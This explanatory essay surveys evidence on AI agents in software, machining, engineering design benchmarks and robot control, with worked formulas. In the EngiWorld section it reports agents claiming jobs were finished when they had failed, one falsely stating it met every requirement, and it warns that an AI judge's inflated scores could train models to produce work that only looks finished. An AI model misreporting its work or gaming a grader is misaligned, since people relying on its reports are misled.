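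*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. It studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

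Comparing AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after that person began using AI, and used developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months to allow for general trends. Their basic model was

log(y) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + ε

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer wrote in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and ε is unexplained variation. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and Post is 1 after the company announced its target. A β₁ of 0.11 corresponds to an increase of about 12%.

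Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it kept rising with practice. In the tenth month after the announcement, output per person was nearly double the old level. With stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain at the developers' actual level of use was about 1.5-fold.

The added pull requests were larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come only from splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues cannot give an exact causal effect. They treat the result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because this company was unusually well prepared.

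A third result suggests that AI increases coding more than it increases finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%.

### Amdahl's law

These results fit together better once coding is treated as one part of the job. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

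S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding is 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, which makes it 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only 1.43 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share ten times faster | That share instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
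| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's numbers fit this pattern. A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much coding activity. If coding made up about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times faster while nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. This is only a rough consistency check, because 180% is the upper end of their findings and releases differ in size.

AI can also add work, such as writing instructions, waiting for output and correcting it. If this work takes a share c of the original time, c is added to the denominator. With coding at 30% of the job and ten times faster, a c of 0.27 would cancel the gain, and a c of 0.46 would make the job take 19% longer, as in METR's first trial. METR's tasks probably involved more coding than that, so the added work would have to be larger to produce the same slowdown.

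In He and colleagues' study, much of the extra work fell on other people. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. By Amdahl's law, AI can double output only if it speeds up at least half of the work involved, unless people also do less of that work. Both probably happened here, since by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored and some human checking had become lighter.

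The Bun port was faster because nearly all of the work was suitable for agents. Three engineer-years are about 700 working days, so finishing in 11 days was more than 60 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible only if agents sped up over 98% of the work. If one engineer had also spent the three months before the stable release entirely on the port, the speedup would fall to about nine times, although a port by hand would have needed testing too.

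Agents will speed up a smaller share of the work on a new product. If firmware were a fifth of the work on the pump, writing it instantly would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast.

### Which other tasks agents are taking over

The 30% in Amdahl's formula is not fixed, because agents are taking over tasks related to coding. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the announcement. The rates of reverts (undoing a change) and post-merge fixes per pull request did not rise. This is encouraging, but twice as many pull requests at the same rates still means about twice as many faulty changes. The rates also exclude faults nobody has noticed yet.

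Claude also does some of Bun's debugging. Since the port, Bun's team has run a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software to make it fail. When the fuzzer finds a bug in one of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, it passes the bug to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July, 100 billion test runs had led to about 15 such fixes. The team had also completed 11 rounds of automated security review.

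OpenAI's audit shows that agents can help judge the tests themselves. The agent-assisted review found four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did, but fewer than half as many cases in which a test checked too little. For a pump, a test that checks too little is the more dangerous mistake, because faulty firmware would pass.

There is much less evidence that agents can decide what a product should do. In the Bun port, Sumner made the important choices, and in SWE-bench someone had already reported the problem. The company's count of pull requests does not show whether customers needed the new features. Agents will probably take over most software testing and routine review before they can reliably choose requirements, because a program can score far more of the testing and review.

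### Whether the code lasts

Software engineers spend much of their time changing old code, and AI seems to help less with that work. He and his colleagues found larger gains in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, and hardly any in older ones. The company's oldest code dates from 2012. A pump in its tenth year of service would run code of about that age, written for chips and tools that newer engineers may never have used.

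Earlier studies disagree about whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. Some of those that He and colleagues review find that AI tools add technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and that developers rewrite agents' code more often. Others find that AI weakens developers' understanding of their own code. But in one controlled experiment, code written with AI was no harder for developers to extend later than other code.

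This evidence covers a much shorter period than the life of a medical device. At He and colleagues' company, the share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so most of that code was less than six months old when the study ended. The Rust version of Bun is also a few months old, and Sumner says his team finds it easy to follow because it closely resembles the Zig code they already knew. If agents had written a team's firmware from the start, its engineers would have no earlier version to rely on and would have to learn the code well enough to repair it ten years later.

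## Designing physical parts and planning how to make them

An agent can test firmware in minutes, but a metal bracket has to be made before anyone can load and measure it. That requires planning which machine and cutting tools to use, what order to make the cuts in and how to hold the metal. Language models did very badly at this kind of planning in 2025.

### One slender brass part

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts, asked leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. A lathe spins the part against a tool, while a mill spins the tool against a clamped part. The part is 3/16 inch (4.76 mm) thick and more than ten times as long as it is thick, with fine threads, small cross-holes and two flats cut into its round surface. He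 says most machinists in a prototype shop would find it routine.

Most of the models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-Pro, could not visually identify the part's features correctly. They missed the flats and holes or reported nonexistent holes along the part's length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features in about one attempt in four. But it always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which a machinist needs to know about when choosing a cutter.

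Gemini sometimes saw the part fairly accurately, so Karvonen could judge its physical reasoning separately from its vision, and he found the reasoning poor. Gemini typically clamped one end in a block, machined the flats, then turned the block 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole. This is impossible because the block is still gripping the end where the hole belongs. Gemini also suggested drills that would hit a nearby shoulder, and it ignored the risk that such a thin part would bend or vibrate. When Karvonen asked about vibration, it proposed the textbook solution for long parts, a tailstock, which is a support that presses on the free end. Karvonen says this part's end is too small for one and the pressure could bow the soft brass.

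He also tried OpenAI's o3, which came out the same month. Its visual perception of the part was better, and it identified the vibration risk. But its plan was to clamp 2.2 inches of the part and then cut it back to a finished length of 2 inches, so the tool would have had to cut inside the clamp.

The test used one part and one judge and produced no score, so it can't show how often models fail at this kind of work. The clamping mistakes are still convincing evidence because no machinist could carry out those plans.

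### How far the part bends

A rod held at one end is a cantilever. A sideways force F at the free end moves that end by

δ = FL³ / (3EI), where I = πd⁴/64

Here L is the rod's length, d its diameter, E the stiffness of the material (about 100 gigapascals for brass), and I a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. For a given diameter, a rod ten diameters long bends (10/3)³ ≈ 37 times as far as one three diameters long. Machinists commonly take extra care once a part is more than three diameters long.

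A modest cutting force of 20 newtons bends a 4.76 mm brass rod by about 0.008 mm if the rod is three diameters long and 0.29 mm if it is ten. The tool removes less metal where the rod bends away from it, so a deflection of 0.29 mm leaves the diameter at the free end 0.57 mm (12%) too large. The rod hardly moves near the clamp, so the part comes out tapered. The rod can also vibrate against the tool, which machinists call chatter, and this ruins the surface.

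Taking several light cuts, as is usually advised, leaves the whole rod thin after the first few, so every later cut bends it. Karvonen instead recommends starting with a much thicker bar, for example 3/4 inch (19 mm), and cutting to the final diameter in one deep pass. If the tool works from the free end towards the clamp, it always cuts where the finished rod joins the uncut bar, so thick metal takes the force. The bar is four times as thick as the rod, so its I is 256 (4⁴) times as large, and 20 newtons would bend it by only about 0.001 mm. A deep cut takes more force, but even 200 newtons would bend the bar by only 0.011 mm.

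Mechanics textbooks routinely include the bending formula, so it was almost certainly in the models' training data, but Gemini failed to identify it as relevant to this part. By contrast, Karvonen says machinists learn the thick-bar method from mentors, and it contradicts the standard guidelines.

### Newer models on similar parts

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Karvonen's test with a 2026 model. Repeating it with the same part would prove little, because he put his own plan for making it online and newer models may have trained on it.

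The closest equivalent is a weekend project described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* by Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo. The project tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, on engineering drawings of two parts to be made on a lathe. Each model had to list every operation in a fixed format, and a program checked the plan on 30 to 50 points, such as the choice of tool and the order of the cuts.

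The models sometimes planned the easier part correctly, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder one. A plan can score high and still fail, because one mistake usually makes the later steps impossible. If a plan has 40 checks and a model passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 45% of its plans will be completely right.

The models' mistakes were less basic than in 2025. Every model rejected a bar that was long enough for the part but left too little metal to grip. The models usually aimed for the middle of the permitted size range, and they removed the tailstock before cutting off the finished part. But they also confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, or left out the tailstock in one plan after using it correctly in another. Asking them to review their own plans did not help, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

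When a model omits a step that it can do correctly elsewhere, the problem is reliability rather than missing knowledge. The models have probably improved since Karvonen's test, but Andy's parts needed only a lathe, so they did not require the awkward change of clamping that Gemini failed to handle.

### Designs that software checks

*MillBill* (2026), a larger test published in November, compares ways of writing control programs for a milling machine, using 100 parts from a public library. Each system received a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the part, the starting block and a list of cutters. A simulator worked out which material the program would remove and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

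GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote their own code, with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. In the MillBill system, a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses only the operations, tools and cutting speeds. Conventional geometry software calculates the tool's path, simulates the cut and reports any errors. The system makes up to three attempts.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
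|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| MillBill's software without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% |

Astra's result is impressive for a model that could not check its work in the simulator. But 94.3% is the average share of a part's surface that was within tolerance, not the share of parts that were usable. A bracket with 6% of its surface outside the tolerance may well be scrap, especially if the tool has cut too deep, because the removed metal can't be put back.

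The best result came mostly from conventional software following standard workshop practice, which reached 97.0% alone. Adding the language model raised this by less than half a percentage point. Although the comparison did not include a human machinist, it shows that much of this work can be automated without a larger model. That helps manufacturers but does little to support the case for scaling.

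The simulator also leaves out the physics that matters most in Karvonen's test. It treats the part as rigid and ignores clamps, vibration and tool wear. The researchers acknowledge that a program that passes may fail on a real machine. A similar lathe simulator would give a perfect score to a plan that cut the brass rod in light passes, although the real rod would bend by nearly three times the permitted error.

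*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a much wider range of engineering work. The benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. Software reopens the files an agent produces and checks properties such as dimensions, simulation results and circuit connections. Most tasks count as solved only if the work passes every check.

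Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. In mechanical design, the two scored 45.1 and 42.6, respectively. Experts prepared a reference solution for each task, so people can evidently do the work. However, the published results don't compare the models with human engineers.

Machining was the weakest field for every model, and none scored above 12.5% on its 16 tasks. These scores are far below Astra's 94.3% in the milling test, but Gao and colleagues tested older models, made them operate professional software and used a standard closer to a workshop's, giving no credit for a mostly correct part.

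Agents had even more trouble when a job involved several programs, succeeding in only 6 of 168 attempts. When the researchers gave agents four of the same problems without prescribing the software or the steps, 13 of 28 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 28 in the original version. The agents could often solve the problem but not pass the work between programs. In one case, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it. An infusion pump's housing would go through the same kind of sequence, from a CAD model to a strength simulation to a machining program.

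The agents were also poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Opus 5's, the agent declared the job finished. One agent wrote in its final report that it had met every requirement, although it had assigned a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board.

A checker for structures has to test strength as well as shape. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for rewarding designs that merely resemble a reference. Its benchmark contains 50 design briefs drawn from sources such as patents, supplier data sheets and engineering standards. Each design is tested with finite element analysis, which divides it into small pieces and calculates its stresses, movements, vibration frequencies and resistance to buckling.

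Chip design is closer to software than to machining, because designers describe the logic in code and simulate it before anyone makes the chip. Gao and colleagues review older benchmarks that include VerilogEval, which checks 156 design problems by simulation, and RTLLM, which also scores a chip's power use, speed and area. Simulation gives a model nearly the same quick feedback as a software test. But if a mistake reaches the finished chip, the manufacturer has to make the chip again.

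### Work that professionals judge

Software cannot check whether a client would accept a design, so two benchmarks use human judges. The benchmarks' results give very different impressions of how close AI is to professional work.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to compare models with professionals in 44 occupations, including mechanical engineers. Industry experts see a model's work next to a professional's and choose the better one. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. It matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, and the top model in OpenAI's updated results did so in about 74%. These figures are averages over all occupations, so they don't show how well models do a mechanical engineer's work.

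The latest scores on GDPval's tasks, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, rank models against each other and don't include people. Claude Opus 5.5 is first at 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder is second at 1,857. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a nine-point lead is almost a tie.

AI agents look much less capable on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

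By July 2026 the best score had risen to about 16%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both report 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 15.8%, or 38 of 240. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

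Better models account for only part of the improvement. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing per project, while the median project had originally cost the client $200. Even a system that always succeeded would save only $50 on a median-priced project if it used its whole budget.

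The judges objected to flaws in the design projects. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked careless. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model was bare and misshapen, so a builder could not have used the picture as a guide to the design.

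### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both benchmarks compare AI with paid professionals and count a tie as a success, so a stricter pass mark is probably not the main reason for the gap. Improvements in the models do not explain it either, since the original scores came out only about a month apart.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own projects are complete freelance commissions that took people 28.9 hours on average, and many require a 3D model, a video or an architectural drawing. For an infusion pump, writing the test report is more like a GDPval task, while delivering the housing design is more like one of the freelance projects.

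The need to operate graphical programs is a more likely cause of the low scores than the length of the projects. All seven models that Gao and colleagues tested scored lower with a screen and mouse than with typed commands. In the 2026 results, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, although METR's software tests had found lower scores on longer tasks. Developers may be able to fix the difficulty with graphical programs without giving the models a deeper understanding of materials or forces.

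Checking such work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. After the researchers calibrated it on older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% that human judges gave. If a developer used such a judge's scores as training rewards, a model could learn to produce designs that merely look finished.

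Neither benchmark covers the whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores to rise along with practical usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean full automation. The freelance index also leaves out physical work, projects that depend on talking to people, and results that can't be judged until later. Those exclusions cover a large part of developing a pump, including interviews with nurses, prototype tests and the trial on the wards.

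### Unwritten knowledge and slow feedback

Karvonen attributes the models' failures mainly to missing data. Much of machining is tacit knowledge that people learn at the machine because writing it down would take too long. Software engineers do not record all their reasoning either, but they leave behind code and a history of every change. In a workshop, the equivalent information is in the contact between the tool and the metal. Karvonen points out that a fingertip can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch (0.025 mm), which would not show up on video.

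This explains why a model might not know the thick-bar method, but not why it makes the clamping mistakes, because anyone can work out from the shape of the part and the clamp that the tool is blocked. Developers can use geometry software to train models on that kind of spatial problem without relying on a machinist's memories.

Some of the missing data may also exist already. Andy suspects that machine shops' old hard drives hold a vast number of part drawings and the programs used to make them. Those files would be valuable for training, although a program does not record why the machinist chose a particular clamp or how many parts went wrong first.

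A second problem is that practice is expensive. Karvonen says he caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning, and that a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. Reinforcement learning may take thousands of attempts, which is practical when a program can score code but not when each attempt uses up metal and machine time.

Some defects also take years to appear. Karvonen's example is badly applied waterproofing, which may not cause rot until long after the builder has left. Suppose a new seal raises the share of pumps that fail each year from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a manufacturer would have to follow about 2,300 pumps with each kind of seal for a year. That year of work would give the model one piece of feedback on one design choice.

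### What simulation can replace

The strongest reply is that models can practise in simulators. Karvonen partly agrees, saying that existing software simulates most cutting operations accurately. Developers could also generate large numbers of artificial parts for models to train on.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads simulation results as text, changes the dimensions of a part and tries again. A simple elastic part takes less than a second to simulate. A stent, the small tube that a balloon expands inside an artery, takes about two hours because the metal stretches permanently and touches other surfaces. Ten thousand attempts at the stent would take 20,000 hours of simulation. Running them on 1,000 computers would take less than a day, which is expensive but far more practical than making 10,000 stents.

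A model trained in simulation learns only the effects its simulator includes, and machining simulators often leave out important ones. *CNCGEN* (2026), which trains a network on artificial parts, checks which material the cutter removes but not cutting force, tool bending, chatter, heat or wear. Its 800 real test records cover only a limited range of workshop practices.

Developers can add some of the missing physics easily. The formula for the brass rod takes one line of code, and a simulator that included it would stop rewarding plans that bend the part too far. Chatter is harder to add because it depends on the stiffness of the particular machine, tool and clamp, which somebody has to measure. Other effects vary with the batch of material or the age of the part. The table shows the approximate limits for an infusion pump, based on general engineering practice.

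| Work on the pump | What software usually predicts well | What usually needs a physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Control circuit | Logic and timing | Interference from nearby equipment |
| Metal bracket in use | Stress and bending under a known load | Cracks after years of use, loosening screws |
| Milling the bracket | Which material the cutter removes | Chatter, slipping in the clamp, tool wear |
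| Moulded housing | How plastic fills the mould | Exact warping, differences between batches |
| Seals and tubing | Fit when new | Friction, swelling, ageing |

Karvonen also worries that models trained in simulation may turn out like the engineers machinists often complain about, who know the formulas and the design software but not what a workshop can make. Human engineers usually overcome this by making parts and seeing what goes wrong. A model could learn similarly if a workshop measured each trial part and returned the results, but today a person usually has to load the machine, feel the edge of the part and notice when the cut sounds wrong.

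## Controlling robots

If a robot could load the machine and feel the edge of the part, a model could try out a machining plan without a person's help. How well language models control robots depends heavily on what kind of command they have to give. In a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from five developers at four levels of control:

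- **Direct control.** At every step, the model chooses the motors' torques (twisting forces) or a small movement of the gripper.
- **Written code.** The model writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and the program then runs on its own.
- **Training a controller.** The model designs a small network and a reward, then trains the network in simulation by reinforcement learning.
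- **Supervising a trained controller.** The model gives high-level orders, such as a walking speed and direction, to a network that already knows how to move the robot.

A combined score for most of the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score averages normalised results from very different tasks, so 0.389 does not mean the model completed 39% of them.

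### Motors, code and training

Speed is the most obvious obstacle to direct control. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, even without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A robot that loses its balance hits the floor in about a second. So Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command, which means their balancing results show what the models might do if they ran much faster.

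Even with the pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up. The humanoid, which has 29 joints, was even harder to control. No model got it to stand up from a collapsed pose, though newer models were better at keeping it upright when it started on its feet.

Written code gets around the speed problem. A simple program for one joint might calculate the torque as

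τ = K(θ* − θ) − Dω

Here θ is the joint's angle, θ* is the target angle, ω is how fast the joint is turning, and K and D are constants. The model chooses the constants once, and an ordinary processor can then repeat the calculation hundreds of times a second. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Only a few models managed this robustly on the first attempt. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, newer models usually did no better than older ones at first but improved much more after seeing their failures.

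Training a controller usually worked less well than writing one, because the model had to set up the simulation, the reward and the network, and a poor choice in any of them could spoil the result. GPT-5.4 was an exception in a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it. It was the only model that consistently trained a competent player.

An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so the simulator kept running while the models worked out each movement. The models attempted 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received a camera image and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and it replied with seven numbers specifying the next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models often reached the right object and sometimes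 grasped it before failing.

Much of the difficulty was in finding the object. The researchers added a cursor that a model could move across the gripper's camera image to learn what was under it and how far away that was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Longer reasoning made little difference to most results, so letting the same models reason for longer is unlikely to solve the problem.

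### Supervising a trained controller

The models did much better when another network handled the movements. For the four-legged robot, the model only had to choose a speed and direction, and Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks. The models still lost track of the robot's position. In an office, none could steer a real robot through one lap of the corridors. One model wrongly placed a bin safely to the left when it was straight ahead, and the robot dragged the bin along for a couple of metres.

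The arm's trained controller was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed far more of the 40 kitchen tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the VLA alone succeeds in a share v of attempts, and a supervisor spoils a share s of those successes but rescues a share r of the failures. Together they succeed in

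v(1 − s) + (1 − v)r

of attempts, so supervision helps only if (1 − v)r is greater than vs. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time, the supervisor has to rescue failures at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils successes. Mythos Preview did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in familiar scenes. MolmoAct alone completed none of them, so any success under a supervisor was a gain. Mythos Preview completed a significant portion when supervising MolmoAct, while GPT-5.4 and the older Claude models kept following MolmoAct's failing proposals. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks. All the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer supervisors may well do better.

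### How a VLA learns and runs

Developers usually build a VLA by adding a network for movement to a language model that can also process images. The VLA can therefore already recognize a gasket and interpret "put it in the bin". The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a 2026 model that combines a 4-billion-parameter Google language model with an 860-million-parameter network that generates the robot's motions.

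The training examples traditionally come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the camera images, the joint positions and every command. Training reduces the difference between the person's movement a and the network's prediction â. In the simplest version, the penalty is

L = ‖a − â‖²

This method has a weakness similar to the self-conditioning of language models. A small error moves the robot into a position that the demonstrations never covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers counter this by training on examples of people correcting mistakes and by running reinforcement learning on the robot.

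Many designs run at two speeds. In the robot maker Figure's first Helix model, a slow network interpreted the scene and the instruction, while a fast one sent 200 commands a second to 35 joints, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*. Figure later added a third network for balance, trained entirely in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments (Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*). Splitting the work between slow and fast networks removes the speed problem that Anthropic's researchers had to avoid by pausing their simulator.

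### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that collecting it will take far longer than enthusiasts expect. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure, since a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, matching the language data would take 100,000 years.

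Other sources of data have drawbacks. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't reliably extract precise finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is much less reliable for handling objects, which depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

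Datasets have grown enormously since then. The table converts the reported totals to years of continuous recording.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg's estimate) | 876 million | 100,000 |
| Largest robot dataset Goldberg cited, 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |

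*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics start-up Generalist, reports that the company collects more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total of 876 million hours. But its dataset nearly doubled in the five months to April, and if it doubled every six months, it would reach that total in 2031. Paying people $10 an hour to record that much data would cost about $9 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford but most start-ups could not.

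The new recordings also differ from the ones Goldberg counted. Generalist pretrains on data from devices that people wear while they work, and Xiaomi used handheld grippers (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). These methods are cheap because nobody needs a robot to collect the data, but a model then has to transfer what it learned to a machine with different joints and motors. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as chatbots. A VLA may need less because it already has its language model's general knowledge.

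### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks objects to the kind of data rather than the amount. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record and reproduce them for people, and that no comparable technology exists for touch. Sound engineers, for instance, had worked out over decades which parts of a voice signal a listener needs.

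A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could see as well as before and could still feel the forces in her muscles. A video of the first attempt would show her finger movements but not the sensations that guided them.

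Brooks concluded in 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He has a stake in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots, but reviewers of manufacturing research agree with him about the limits of vision. In *Toward General Physical Intelligence for Resilient Agile Manufacturing Automation* (2025), Kanta, Tavassoli and colleagues write that cameras cannot measure an object's weight or detect the first signs of slipping, and that touch greatly improves tasks such as pushing a peg into a tight hole. Fitting a seal in an infusion pump is one such task.

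Some developers now appear to accept part of his argument. When Brooks wrote, Figure was promoting training from first-person video. *Project Go-Big* reported that Figure's robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from such video alone, but navigation hardly tests how well a robot uses its fingers. Helix 02, Figure's later model, uses data from touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. These sensors help while the robot works, but they can't supply the sensations missing from videos of people.

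### What more data has achieved

The best evidence against both critics is that robots improve steadily with more data. Generalist found that the prediction error after fine-tuning follows a power law, like the loss of a language model:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Success on real robots also rose in Generalist's blind comparisons, where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports consistent gains as its robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

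Video from cameras that people wear helps too. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that robots' dexterity improved consistently as human recordings increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), which mixed equal amounts of human and robot data, the human recordings seemed to hinder learning when the dataset was small and help when it was large. This could explain why some earlier attempts to have robots learn from people were disappointing.

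However, steady improvement can still be slow. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested a model on unfamiliar situations without extra training:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% |

Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 30,000 hours cut the failure rate from 72.7% to 55.9%. If each further sixfold increase cut failures by the same proportion, reaching 90% success would take about 120,000 times as much data as the larger set, or some 400,000 years of recordings. Two points are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but the result is closer to Goldberg's view than to the companies'. The model also failed all 240 attempts at working a zip. Zips depend on small forces that a camera can hardly detect, though the failures may have had other causes.

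*The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that data which teaches a robot to handle more objects and rooms does not by itself make its movements more exact. For example, a robot that can pick up any seal may still be unable to fit it into place. The paper cites RT-2, an early VLA from Google DeepMind. What RT-2 learned from the web let it follow new instructions but did not make its movements more precise.

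Companies get much higher success rates by fine-tuning a model for each job. Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, averaged 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for a model without pretraining. Each task needed about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took 34. Without human intervention, it packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row. With 95% confidence, 86 straight successes show only that the failure rate is below about 3.4%. Generalist chose these tasks itself and says that others it tried fell short of 99%.

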